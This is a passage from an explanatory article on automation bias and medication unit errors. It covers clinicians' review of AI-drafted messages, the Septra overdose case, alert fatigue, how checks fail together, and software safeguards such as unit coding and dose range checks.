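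Clinicians also seem to filter out many bad drafts of patient messages. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, while the comparison drafts averaged 0.69. A larger share of the errors in the drafts they used involved subtle clinical reasoning, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care. To notice such an omission, a clinician has to think about what the draft should have said as well as read it.

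### Time and the effort of checking

Physicians often have little time for this kind of review. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each. *Why we still miss breast cancers* lists time pressure, fatigue and multitasking among the causes of inattention in radiology. But none of the experiments discussed here varied the time available, so they can't show how much haste contributes to automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse when some of the recommendations were wrong.

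Liu and colleagues report that people are more likely to defer to AI when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI helps more with radiology than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check an area the AI has marked by looking at it again, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly or telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. In a dosing tool, a physician who asked for "the same dose in a liquid" might get a new unit along with the new form, and would have to check the whole order again.

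Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that correcting errors in AI-drafted patient messages can use up the time the drafts were supposed to save. A physician under pressure to work faster then has a reason to edit less.

A unit is easier to verify than a diagnosis. Comparing a suggested dose of 500 g with the drug's maximum dose takes a few seconds. Most of the effort is in looking up the maximum, which the physician has to do before knowing whether anything is wrong. Difficulty of verification is therefore a weaker explanation for why physicians accept unit errors than for why they accept diagnostic ones, unless the order also requires converting from milliequivalents or adjusting for weight.

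### Evidence that physicians don't simply copy

The largest real-world trial discussed here found no sign of copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centers to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to go straight to the specialist. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report.

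The researchers then tested whether software could tell the specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from their notes on patients who had not. The software did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. If the specialists had been pasting in the chatbot's text or routinely adopting unusual recommendations, some difference should have appeared.

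Still, this comparison would probably miss a rare error. The diagnoses in the chatbot's reports largely agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7 percent of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7 percent. Most of the remaining notes gave no diagnosis. When a report matches what the physician would have written anyway, the note is the same whether the physician copied the report or judged independently. One accepted mistake among hundreds of sound recommendations would hardly change the overall pattern. The reports also did not recommend doses for specialists to approve.

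Physicians can also rely on AI too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians would have done much better by copying its answers. The trial did not establish why they didn't benefit, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

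Low use of AI drafts is further evidence against automatic acceptance. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4 percent of the drafts available to them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world pilots, and clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used. But clinicians may reject a draft because it is too long or sounds wrong, so low use is weak evidence that they would notice a wrong dose in a draft that sounds right.

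### From these tasks to dosing units

Most participants in these studies were judging images or diagnoses. Two competent radiologists can disagree about a BI-RADS category, so a radiologist can reasonably accept a suggestion that differs from their own view. But no competent physician would defend 500 g of the illustrative drug after comparing it with the maximum dose. The miss rates from the mammography studies may therefore overstate how often physicians would miss a thousandfold error in a familiar tablet. They may be more realistic for a tenfold error, or for an unfamiliar drug ordered as an infusion.

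The studies also contained far more errors than physicians would normally see. The suggestions were wrong for 30 percent of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and for half the cases in one arm of Qazi and colleagues' trial. By comparison, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, of which 1.47 percent had no basis in the source. The reviewers considered 44 percent of those significant, which is about one in every 150 sentences evaluated.

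When a tool makes fewer errors, fewer patients are at risk, but each error may be harder to catch. A physician whose tool has been correct all month has had no chance to become suspicious, unlike a study participant who sees several bad suggestions in an hour.

### One unit error in 2,000 suggestions

Suppose a tool gets the unit wrong in one of every 2,000 suggestions, and a physician receives 40 suggestions a day. Both numbers are invented. The physician would see a unit error about once every 50 working days. At the error rate in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the same physician would see 12 wrong suggestions a day.

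If errors occurred independently, there would be a 37 percent chance that none would occur in a given 50 days. A physician who missed 77.8 percent of them, as the students did with incorrect decision support, would notice about one every 225 working days, or roughly one a year. Unless a pharmacist called about the others, the tool would seem to make one unit error in 9,000 suggestions. It would look more reliable than it was, and the physician would have even less reason to check it.

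Checking would also seem unrewarding. If each check took 30 seconds, 40 checks a day would take 20 minutes, so for each unit error that came up, the physician would spend almost 17 hours checking. The checks might catch other mistakes, but on most days the physician would find no unit errors.

Research suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. When almost every case is normal, people may want stronger evidence before they call one abnormal. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers. Even without AI, they had markedly higher sensitivity than the original readers had in routine screening, but they also raised more false alarms.

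Part of that gap may come from how the cases were chosen, since a cancer that appears between screenings counts as a miss for the original reader. Cancer is also much more common in screening than the unit error in this example. In the large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. A radiologist is also reading specifically to find cancer, while a physician signing orders is mainly trying to treat the patient.

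Unlike a small tumor, which can be hard to see even when someone is looking for it, "500 g" is easy to read. Rarity probably makes physicians less likely to check the unit, but a physician who does check should usually be able to tell whether it is right. None of the studies discussed here measured how often physicians catch a unit error that occurs once in thousands of orders.

Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people become worse at noticing failures as automation becomes more reliable. A more accurate dosing tool could still be safer overall, even if physicians missed a larger share of its errors. Suppose unit errors fell from one in 2,000 suggestions to one in 20,000, while the share that physicians missed rose from 50 to 90 percent. Physicians would then approve 4.5 unit errors per 100,000 suggestions instead of 25.

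## Why later checks fail together

After a physician signs a wrong order, a pharmacist, a dispensing machine and a nurse can still stop it. If each checked the dose independently, very few such errors would reach a patient. In the Septra overdose, however, a teenager's order for 38½ times the right dose passed all of these checks in a single day.

### The Septra overdose

Most of the details come from Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who interviewed the staff involved for his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. According to O'Reilly's *The Error*, a chapter of that book, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia entered the university's children's hospital on July 26, 2013, for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, and the hospital meant to continue that dose.

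One tablet counts as 160 mg. The order that reached the pharmacy was for 160 mg/kg. O’Reilly's *The Patient*, another chapter, puts Pablo's weight at about 85 lb, or 38.6 kg, so the software would have worked out roughly this:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

The order came to 38½ tablets, presumably because the software rounded to the nearest half tablet. The number of tablets almost matches his weight in kilograms because the dose ordered per kilogram was the same as the strength of one tablet. A 60 kg teenager's order would have been for 60 tablets.

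The unit error occurred while the resident was correcting an earlier order. Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, reports that the resident had first ordered the drug by weight and that the pharmacist asked her to change the dose to 160 mg. The weight-based dose presumably didn't match a whole tablet. The resident typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the order was still set to mg/kg.

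Salber says the system defaulted to whichever unit the doctor had used last. In his own shorter accounts, Wachter says only that the screen was set to mg/kg and the doctor didn't realize it. If Salber is right, the software was more likely to mislead a doctor fixing a weight-based order than one writing a new order in milligrams. The overdose occurred when the doctor made a change that the pharmacist had requested as part of his job.

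In *Video Transcript*, a short talk on alert fatigue, Wachter says that an alert told the resident the order was an overdose and she clicked out of it. The order then went to the pharmacist, who, according to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, had to approve every medication order on the pediatric service before it could reach a nurse. He also got an alert and clicked out of it. In Lean Blog's interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says the pharmacist was sharing a space the size of a motor home with three other pharmacists while alerts came up on other orders.

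The hospital's $7 million dispensing robot then collected 38½ tablets, sealed them in bar-coded packages and bound the packages onto half a dozen plastic rings. Rough Type, technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, quotes the pharmacist's explanation that the hospital no longer had a pharmacist check the robot's output because the robot was so accurate. The robot filled this order exactly as written, too.

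The nurse who received the packages had worked at the hospital for about 10 months and was covering an unfamiliar floor. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that she thought the dose seemed high but didn't ask the head nurse, who was busy. When she scanned the first tablet, the system confirmed the full dose, and she wondered whether Pablo was in a research program. Wachter told Lean Blog that she also knew a doctor and a pharmacist had handled the order, and that she didn't want to look dumb.

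Pablo might have objected, but Salber reports that his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. He swallowed them all. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), he later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over". He then had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care, and the hospital did not fire anyone.

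### What each check compared

The checks look like a long row of defenses, but most of them never asked whether 6,176 mg was a sensible dose.

| Check | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resident re-entering the order | The number she typed with the 160 she had been asked for | Match |
| Dose alerts to the resident and the pharmacist | The ordered dose with what the software treated as an overdose | Error found, alerts dismissed |
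| Pharmacist's approval | The order with a normal dose, in principle; possibly with his own request for 160 | Approved |
| Robot | The tablets it collected with the quantity in the order | Match |
| Nurse looking at the tablets | The quantity with what she was used to giving | Doubt |
| Bar-code scan | The packages with the order | Match |

The entries for the resident and the pharmacist are partly guesswork, since nobody can know exactly what they looked at. But Wachter gave a similar explanation in a talk described in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015). He said the staff saw the right number, as they expected, but missed that the dose was calculated on the wrong basis.

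The alerts and the nurse's first look at the tablets were the two checks in the table that clearly compared the dose with something outside the order. Both detected the overdose. They produced three warnings, counting each alert separately, and someone set each one aside.

The robot and the scanner could not have detected the error. Wachter says the bar code is used at that stage "to defend the order", meaning that it makes sure the nurse gives what the doctor and pharmacist have approved. That helps when a nurse has picked up the wrong drug or walked into the wrong room. But if this nurse had scanned one tablet, the correct dose, and stopped, the system would have flagged that as an error. For the illustrative order of 500 g, it would accept the first tablet and require 999 more.

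The scan gives the same result whether an order is right or wrong, so it gave the nurse no reason to feel more confident. The two earlier approvals were better evidence, because pharmacists and physicians do reject some wrong orders, but their value depended on whether each reviewer had judged the dose. A resident who knows that a pharmacist reviews every order has a reason to spend less time on an alert, and a pharmacist who trusts the resident has a reason to do the same. The nurse may then treat the approvals as two independent opinions when neither reviewer may have examined the dose closely.

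Checks can also fail together because they rely on the same wrong fact. In the case described in AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake*, a triage nurse recorded a 25 lb toddler's weight as 25 kg, and no other provider caught the error during the emergency visit. The toddler's 225 mg dose was about 20 mg/kg at her actual weight, but two people who separately recalculated it from the chart would both have got 9 mg/kg.

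### Would a person have noticed the tablets?

Wachter believes that the older way of filling the order would have stopped the error. A pharmacy technician pouring tablets out of a jar would have wondered about halfway through what was going on and asked the pharmacist. That seems likely, and Carr makes the same argument about the robot, but people can handle an absurd quantity of a drug without stopping to question it.

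In a case on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety website of a US health agency, a physician correctly ordered 800 mg of intravenous phenytoin, but the nurse misread the order as 8,000 mg. Each vial held 250 mg, so the correct dose needed 4 vials. The nurse took 32 vials from three dispensing machines and needed two infusion bags and an extra line to give it all. The patient died several minutes after the infusion.

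No computer had recommended that dose, so deference to a recommendation can't explain it. Perhaps the nurse had accepted the number and then treated the vials as a chore to get through. The nurses who responded to the emergency noticed the dozens of vials, but by then they had a reason to look for a cause. A large quantity of a drug is a better warning to someone who doesn't already have an explanation for it, and a busy technician would have had the printed label for 38½ tablets as an explanation.

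### The diltiazem case

Staff may also fail to act when two records clearly conflict. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an elderly patient admitted to a Canadian hospital with new seizures. The admission orders included 300 mg of phenytoin, handwritten under its brand name, Dilantin.

Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada Automation Bias and Automation Complacency* (2016) explains how the order changed. A pharmacy staff member who was fairly new to the area typed "DIL" into the computer and was interrupted. When they returned to the task, they entered 300 mg of diltiazem, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure.

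Meanwhile, staff on the ward had correctly copied the order by hand onto the medication administration record, the list nurses work from. A nurse had checked the copy against the original and cosigned it. Another nurse went to the automated dispensing cabinet, a locked machine that releases drugs on the ward. As PSQH recounts, this nurse noticed that the cabinet's display didn't match the record and assumed the display was right. The patient received one dose of long-acting diltiazem. Staff found the error the next morning, when the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

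The nurse trusted the cabinet's record over the handwritten entry, which was more reliable. Someone had verified the handwritten entry against the physician's order, while the cabinet displayed what one interrupted person had typed. On the ward, the nurse may have taken the cabinet's screen to represent the whole pharmacy. The matching "300 mg" may also have made the difference look like two names for one drug, although that is only a guess.

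This error involved the wrong drug rather than the wrong unit, but a nurse could respond the same way to a record that gives milligrams and a cabinet that displays grams. In the Septra case, the scanner could compare the tablets only with the faulty order. In this case, the hospital had a correct record and the nurse saw the conflict, but the check still failed because the nurse assumed the machine was right and didn't call anyone.

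### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many that don't matter. Wachter says that in one month UCSF's doctors received 30,000 medication and other pop-up alerts and its pharmacists received 160,000, or more than 5,000 a day. According to O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, the resident in the Septra case had found the alerts a constant nuisance, since even Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child set one off.

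*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined two Saudi hospitals where 5,114,310 prescribed medications produced 4,446,730 alerts. Staff overrode 95 percent of them, with no recorded reason for 37.7 percent. Outpatient prescribing produced 38 alerts per 100 medications. Inpatient prescribing produced 323, so a doctor ordering ten drugs on a ward could expect about 32 alerts.

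These hospitals are not unusual. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, cites override rates above 90 percent and warns that repeated false alarms can turn overriding into a habit. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* reports that override rates were as high as they had been more than a decade earlier. It also notes that there is little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts a prescriber can tolerate.

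These rates are percentages of alerts, not of orders or errors, so a 95 percent override rate does not mean that staff ignored 95 percent of dangerous doses. If only 5 percent of a hospital's alerts mattered and staff heeded exactly those, its override rate would also be 95 percent. The Saudi figure covers every type of alert, and duplicate-drug and allergy warnings may have little in common with a warning about a 38-fold overdose. When reviewers there judged a sample of 307 alerts, they most often found fault with overrides of drug allergy alerts.

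Some people do heed alerts. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* cites an American hospital where tenfold dosing errors with psychiatric drugs fell from 5 to 3 percent after it introduced dosing alerts. That is a substantial drop, but three-fifths of the errors remained.

Alert fatigue matters especially when two people rely on the same kind of warning. At UCSF, the resident and the pharmacist both received many irrelevant alerts, and both clicked past the one that mattered. Sending the warning to two people added less protection than it seemed to, because both were used to dismissing alerts for the same reason.

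### The arithmetic of shared failure

People who study accidents often use James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which O'Reilly's *The System* introduces. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an error reaches the patient only when the holes line up. How often they line up depends on whether the safeguards fail independently.

Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of wrong orders. This number and the others in this example are illustrative. If the checks fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

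0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that for 5 percent of wrong orders, some shared cause makes all three checks miss. It could be a wrong weight in the chart or a habit of dismissing alerts. Each check still misses 10 percent overall, so its miss rate for the remaining orders, *q*, has to satisfy

0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, which gives *q* ≈ 0.053.

The share that gets past all three is then

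0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 1 in 20.

That is 50 times as many errors, even though each check on its own is no worse. The next table adds a milder case, in which the shared cause affects 1 percent of wrong orders, and shows the effect of adding a fourth check of the same quality.

| Wrong orders affected by a shared cause | Get past three checks | Get past four checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
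| 1 percent | About 1 in 93 | About 1 in 99 |
| 5 percent | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 20 |

If the checks were independent, a fourth would stop nine-tenths of the errors that the first three missed, but it stops almost none of them when all four are subject to a shared cause that affects 5 percent of wrong orders. A hospital in that position would prevent far more errors by reducing the share of wrong orders affected by that cause from 5 percent to 1 percent than by adding another check.

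A hospital could easily misjudge which row it is in, because testing the pharmacist or the nurse alone would show a 10 percent miss rate in every row. The difference appears only when someone follows the same wrong orders through all the checks. With independent checks, each reviewer misses 10 percent of the errors that the previous reviewer missed. In the 5 percent row, the second reviewer misses about 53 percent of the errors that got past the first, and the third misses about 95 percent of those that got past both.

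If the checks were independent, two reviewers would both approve only 1 wrong order in 100. With the 5 percent shared cause, they would both approve about 1 in 19. Two earlier approvals are therefore still some evidence that an order is right, but much weaker evidence than a nurse might assume. They should count for even less when the amount ordered is implausible, such as half a cup of tablets.

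Real checks won't divide this neatly into a shared cause and independent misses. A distracted pharmacist may be somewhat more likely, but not certain, to miss an error that the physician also missed. The 5 percent is invented, and the Septra case doesn't provide a real value.

In Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor* (2026), Wachter says people are "not built" to stay vigilant over a technology that has been right the last hundred times. He guesses that in the long run, having a second AI check the first will work better than relying on human vigilance. A second model would not get bored or worry about looking foolish. But if both models read the same wrong patient weight or retrieved the same misleading page, they could agree on the same wrong dose.

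### How many errors pharmacists catch

However, pharmacists stop wrong orders every day. Orders that a pharmacist corrects rarely attract the attention given to the Septra overdose, which became the subject of a book because no one stopped it. A pharmacist caught the thousandfold zinc order in 2019 after the hospital's software had let it pass. Wachter has no doubt that computerized ordering has made care safer overall.

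The Welsh study of tenfold errors in children supports the objection, since 30 of the 50 reported errors (60 percent) were intercepted before they reached the child. Pharmacists may not have caught all 30, however. The interception rate for all tenfold errors is also probably lower, because someone had to notice an error before it could be reported, and an error that reaches a child may go unnoticed.

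The Australian chart audit avoided that problem by looking for errors that staff had missed. It found that staff had detected only about a quarter of potentially serious errors. The two results may not conflict, because a tenfold error should be easier to spot than most serious prescribing errors. But if ordinary checks miss close to three-quarters of serious errors, the 10 percent in the example above is optimistic.

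*Validity of a clinical decision rule based alert system* (2013) compared pharmacists with software. Hospital pharmacists reviewed 5,006 prescription lines as usual, while an alert system checked whether the doses suited patients with poor kidney function. The researchers hid the alerts from both pharmacists and physicians. A senior pharmacist then judged both sets of reviews and found 261 errors by the pharmacists and 143 by the software. These totals count errors in reviewing doses, so they don't show what share of wrong orders the pharmacists stopped, and they depend on one person's judgment.

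Pharmacists and software agreed very little about which doses were wrong. Their concordance was 0.106, where 1 would normally mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. Low agreement can be useful in a pair of checks if each catches what the other misses. If their errors were unrelated, the pharmacists and the software would both have been wrong on only about 7 lines in 5,006.

The pharmacists in that study had to judge each dose themselves because they couldn't see the software's result. At UCSF, the pharmacist saw an order that a doctor had already signed and the kind of warning he was used to dismissing.

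## Software safeguards against unit errors

Software can reject a number that has no unit, offer only the units that make sense for a drug, do the arithmetic, compare the result with stored limits, and show the dose in a form that makes errors easy to see. Fatigue doesn't affect these safeguards, but each works only if somebody has set it up correctly.

### Storing the number with its unit

An order entry system should store a dose as a number with a coded unit, rather than as text. The usual code is UCUM, the Unified Code for Units of Measure, which gives each unit a single spelling that any program can read. For example, a dose of 500 milligrams is stored as the number 500 with the code "mg". If the unit code is missing, the software should reject the number and prompt the user for a unit instead of guessing one.

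Prescribers shouldn't have to type UCUM codes. The UCUM code for microgram is "ug", but prescribers are advised to write "mcg" for safety. Capital letters matter too, since "mg" means milligram and "Mg" means megagram, which is a metric ton. Picking a familiar unit name from a list is safer, while the software stores the matching code.

A general-purpose converter can turn grams into milligrams because both measure mass, but it can't turn international units into milligrams and should reject any request to do so. Milliequivalents are riskier because UCUM defines one equivalent as one mole. That is right for potassium, but a calcium ion carries two charges, so a millimole of calcium is 2 mEq, and a converter using that definition would return 1. Each salt therefore needs its own conversion, which a pharmacist should check.

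An electronic order can still contain a number without a unit. Howlett, Butler and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Technology on Prescribing Errors in Pediatric Intensive Care*, found an order for the antibiotic vancomycin with no unit at an Irish children's hospital that had been prescribing electronically for a year. It was a freeform order, which staff used when the drug or dose they wanted was not in the system's drug file.

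Freeform orders made up 2.6 percent (49) of the electronic orders in the study. After a year, 21.9 percent of freeform orders contained an error, compared with 9.2 percent of the others. Some of that gap may exist because people use freeform orders for unusual drugs. The hospital has since changed the freeform layout to reduce unit errors.

Structured data can't show that a unit is correct. "500 g" is a complete and valid quantity, as was the 160 mg/kg in the Septra order.

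### Allowing only the units that fit the drug

The order form for tablets of the illustrative drug could offer milligrams as the only unit, which would prevent a physician from selecting grams by mistake.

The form also needs a rule for incoming doses in units it doesn't accept. If a language model recommends 500 g, the form could reject the suggestion or convert it to 500,000 mg and pass it to the dose range check. The conversion preserves the error but makes it much easier to see. The form should never keep the 500 and replace "g" with "mg". That would happen to correct this error, but it would also turn a correct 1 g dose of another drug into 1 mg.

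The 2019 zinc template also restricted the unit, but this made things worse because the builder had locked it to milligrams. A restriction helps only if it matches the unit prescribers have in mind. According to Patient Safety Solutions, ISMP responded to the case by advising hospitals to make micrograms the default for zinc in children's parenteral nutrition and to use the same unit in the compounding machine.

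For the other ingredients, ECRI's *Action Needed to Address Risk With Custom and Multi-Chamber Bag Parenteral Nutrition*, which ISMP wrote in 2025, recommends templates with amounts per day for adults and amounts per kilogram per day for children and newborns. It also calls for connecting the ordering system directly to the compounding machine, so that nobody has to retype the order. Without that connection, a second person should independently check the retyped order, and the machine should prompt for that check.

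The 72 kg teenager who received a fraction of his nutrition counted as a child in one system and as an adult in the other. Connected systems therefore need to use the same rule for which patients count as adults, as well as the same list of units.

Hospitals in England largely have to decide for themselves which software safeguards to use against unit errors. HSSIB, the country's health safety investigator, reported in May 2026 that no core national patient safety standards guide the design or purchase of electronic prescribing systems. It warned that functions can vary between systems and between hospitals.

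### What happened to unit errors in Ireland

Howlett and colleagues give the most direct evidence on whether these measures reduce unit errors. They reviewed 3,356 medication orders for 288 patients in a 23-bed pediatric intensive care unit. The orders came from four periods before and after the hospital introduced standardized infusions and then electronic prescribing. Most electronic orders used ready-made menu entries, with limits on dose, dose per kilogram and concentration. The table compares paper orders with electronic orders a year after the switch.

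| Type of error | Paper (1,202 orders) | Electronic, after a year (1,156 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 123 (10.2%) | 113 (9.8%) |
| Wrong unit | 3 | 0 |
| Incomplete order | 22 | 1 |
| Wrongly written infusion rate | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong dose | 29 | 48 |
| Duplicate order | 10 | 21 |

Howlett and colleagues conclude that the new technology eradicated wrong-unit errors, but a fall from three to none could easily be chance. Under the rule of thumb for zero counts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.26 percent after no errors in 1,156 orders, and the rate with paper orders was 0.25 percent.

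The infusion rates are better evidence. This category covers orders that gave a rate in mL instead of mL per hour, or per minute instead of per hour, which are also unit errors. When they are added to the other three, the total falls from 18 to none, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Before the change, staff mixed most infusions separately for each child using the "rule of six". They multiplied the child's weight in kilograms by 6 and added that many milligrams of the drug to 100 mL of fluid. For a 20 kg child, that is 120 mg in 100 mL, or 1,200 mcg/mL. At 1 mL per hour, the child gets 20 mcg per minute, or 1 mcg/kg per minute. Because the concentration depended on weight, it varied from child to child, and each prescription had to state what 1 mL per hour delivered.

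The hospital replaced these mixtures with a few standard concentrations and programmable pumps, so prescribers no longer had to write the rate statement. The share of infusion orders with an error fell from 29.0 to 14.6 percent while orders were still on paper. Most of the remaining errors were in the rate statement, so some prescribers evidently kept writing it. A year after electronic orders replaced handwriting, errors in the rate statement were gone and the infusion error rate was 8.4 percent.

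The overall error rate barely changed because increases in other errors offset the reduction. Wrong doses rose from 29 to 48, and duplicates doubled. The software could not limit how often a drug was given or respond to a patient's blood levels, and Howlett and colleagues think these limitations contributed to more errors with antibiotics and similar drugs. The study relied on errors that pharmacists had noticed and recorded, so it probably missed some in every period.

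### Keeping the arithmetic out of the language model

A language model is useful for finding a weight or a diagnosis in a page of notes, but it doesn't need to do the multiplication. In a safer design, the model passes the drug, the condition and the weight, with its unit, to an ordinary program. For a 50 kg patient taking the illustrative drug at 10 mg/kg, the program looks up the rule, multiplies 10 by 50 and writes 500 mg into the order. Programmers can test that code against thousands of known answers, and it will give the same result every time for the same inputs.

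The dose on the screen also has to come from the program's record. Even if the model receives the correct dose, it can still turn 500 mg into 500 g when it writes its own sentence. To avoid this, the model can leave a blank for the dose in its explanation, and the software can fill it in from the record.

The model can still read the wrong weight or pick the wrong condition, and the program will then calculate accurately from that input. The physician therefore needs to see the inputs along with the result.

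Dosing rules should come from a maintained reference, not from the model or a busy template builder. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health's position statement *Safe and effective dose management in electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems*, last updated in April 2026, says prescribing systems should take both children's doses and safety limits from the *British National Formulary for Children*, which its publishers update every month. Hospitals should add local rules only where necessary and mark them clearly. Dosing rules should also account for the condition being treated, since the correct dose of a drug can differ between diseases.

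RCPCH also wants dosing tools to be regulated as medical devices, because unregulated ones are widely used. In its statement, it concludes that "nothing has materially changed" for prescribers and their patients since a national investigation into weight-based errors.

Taking doses and limits from one source keeps them consistent, but an error in that source, or in a hospital's copy of it, will affect both. If someone builds the rule as 10 g/kg and the limit as 20 g/kg, the check will approve a fatal dose. Having a second person enter a separate maximum for each drug would give some protection.

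Calculators seem to reduce errors. The review *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* includes a study of children's continuous infusions in which 55 percent of hand-calculated orders contained at least one error, compared with 6 percent of orders prepared with an online calculator. High-risk errors fell from 26 percent to none. In a study of complicated doses for obese patients, prescribing errors fell from 43 to 20 percent. The review rates the evidence from both studies as low quality.

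A newer British tool, Touchdose, works out a child's dose from the condition and the patient's details. Patient Safety Learning's *Evaluating the impact of an indication-based, patient-specific prescribing tool on prescribing errors* (2025) reports an error rate of 7.1 percent with standard practice and 1.2 percent with the tool at one London hospital. Clinicians wrote only 241 orders with it, so 1.2 percent is about three errors. The study was not randomized, and the orders written with the tool may have been easier.

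### Amazon Pharmacy's system

MEDIC, the Amazon Pharmacy system that turns physicians' instructions into directions for patients, was an early example of dividing the work between a language model and ordinary software. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages. MEDIC first applies rules to tidy the wording of the prescription. A small language model then picks out the dose, route, frequency and other parts. Finally, ordinary software uses a drug database to assemble those parts into a sentence.

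The last stage stops without producing a direction under any of five conditions:

- The parts conflict with the database.
- One part has more than one value.
- There is a dose but no verb, such as "take".
- The frequency is missing.
- The drug is a tablet or capsule and the dose is missing.

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC on 1,200 prescriptions with a language model that was trained on 1.5 million past directions and wrote the whole sentence itself. The language model's suggestions would have caused 1.51 times as many near-misses as MEDIC's overall, but only 0.58 times as many in the roughly 80 percent of cases where MEDIC gave an answer. MEDIC's overall advantage therefore came from giving no answer in the difficult cases. The language model answered those too, and its confidence scores were misleadingly high.

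This comparison makes MEDIC look slightly better than it is, because when MEDIC produces no directions, a technician has to write them and may make mistakes. The live test, in which near-misses fell by a third, should include those mistakes. A version of Anthropic's Claude given only ten examples had 4.38 times as many near-misses as MEDIC, but language models have improved greatly since then.

None of the five conditions compares the amount with a maximum dose. MEDIC was built to copy a prescription faithfully, so a physician's order for a thousandfold overdose could pass through it if the order's parts were complete and consistent. Wolters Kluwer and Doximity have since announced dosing tools for physicians, but neither announcement is an independent test.

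### The dose range check

A dose range check needs a structured order, a patient and a table of limits. A basic version could work like this:

1. Read the drug, route, number, unit and frequency from the order, and the age and weight from the chart. If anything is missing, stop and ask for it.
2. Find the limits for this drug, route, age group and condition. If there are none, tell the prescriber that the software has not checked the dose, and send the order to a pharmacist.
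3. Convert the dose to the unit of the limits. If no safe conversion exists, stop.
4. If the maximum is per kilogram, multiply it by the patient's weight. If the result is higher than the adult maximum, use the adult maximum.
5. Divide the dose by the maximum. Above 1, show a soft alert. Above 2, apply a hard stop.
6. If the dose is below the minimum, show a soft alert.
7. Multiply the dose by the number of doses a day and repeat the comparison with the daily limits.

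The threshold of 2 in step 5 is only an example. The example drug has a maximum single dose of 1,000 mg, and the table uses an assumed minimum of 250 mg.

| Order | Dose in mg | Compared with the maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | 500 | Half | Accepted |
| 1.5 g | 1,500 | 1.5 times | Soft alert |
| 5 g | 5,000 | 5 times | Hard stop |
| 500 g | 500,000 | 500 times | Hard stop |
| 500 mcg | 0.5 | 1/2,000 | Soft alert for a low dose |

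The order for 500 g is 1,000 times the intended dose but only 500 times the maximum, because the maximum is twice the usual dose. The check can only test whether the dose falls in the acceptable range, not whether it matches what the physician intended.

### What the check misses

Suppose a child weighs 20 kg, or 44 lb, and someone enters the weight as 44 kg. At 15 mg/kg, the right dose is 300 mg, but the software calculates 660 mg, which is 33 mg/kg for this child. A limit set at the adult maximum of 1,000 mg would not catch the error. A per-kilogram limit would not catch it either, because the software divides 660 mg by the entered weight of 44 kg and gets 15 mg/kg.

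Catching this error requires checking the weight itself. A 20 kg child is typically about six years old, and 44 kg would be very heavy for that age. Software could compare each new weight with a growth chart and the child's earlier weights, and ask for confirmation when the difference is large. This check would easily have caught the error for the 17-month-old whose nurse recorded 25 kg. But some children are very heavy, so the software should prompt staff to weigh the child again instead of silently correcting the number.

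If a drug has no stored limit, the software lets any dose through unless it has a safeguard like step 2. This happened with the zinc order in 2019, and it could have happened with any freeform order in the Irish hospital, since those orders had no limits.

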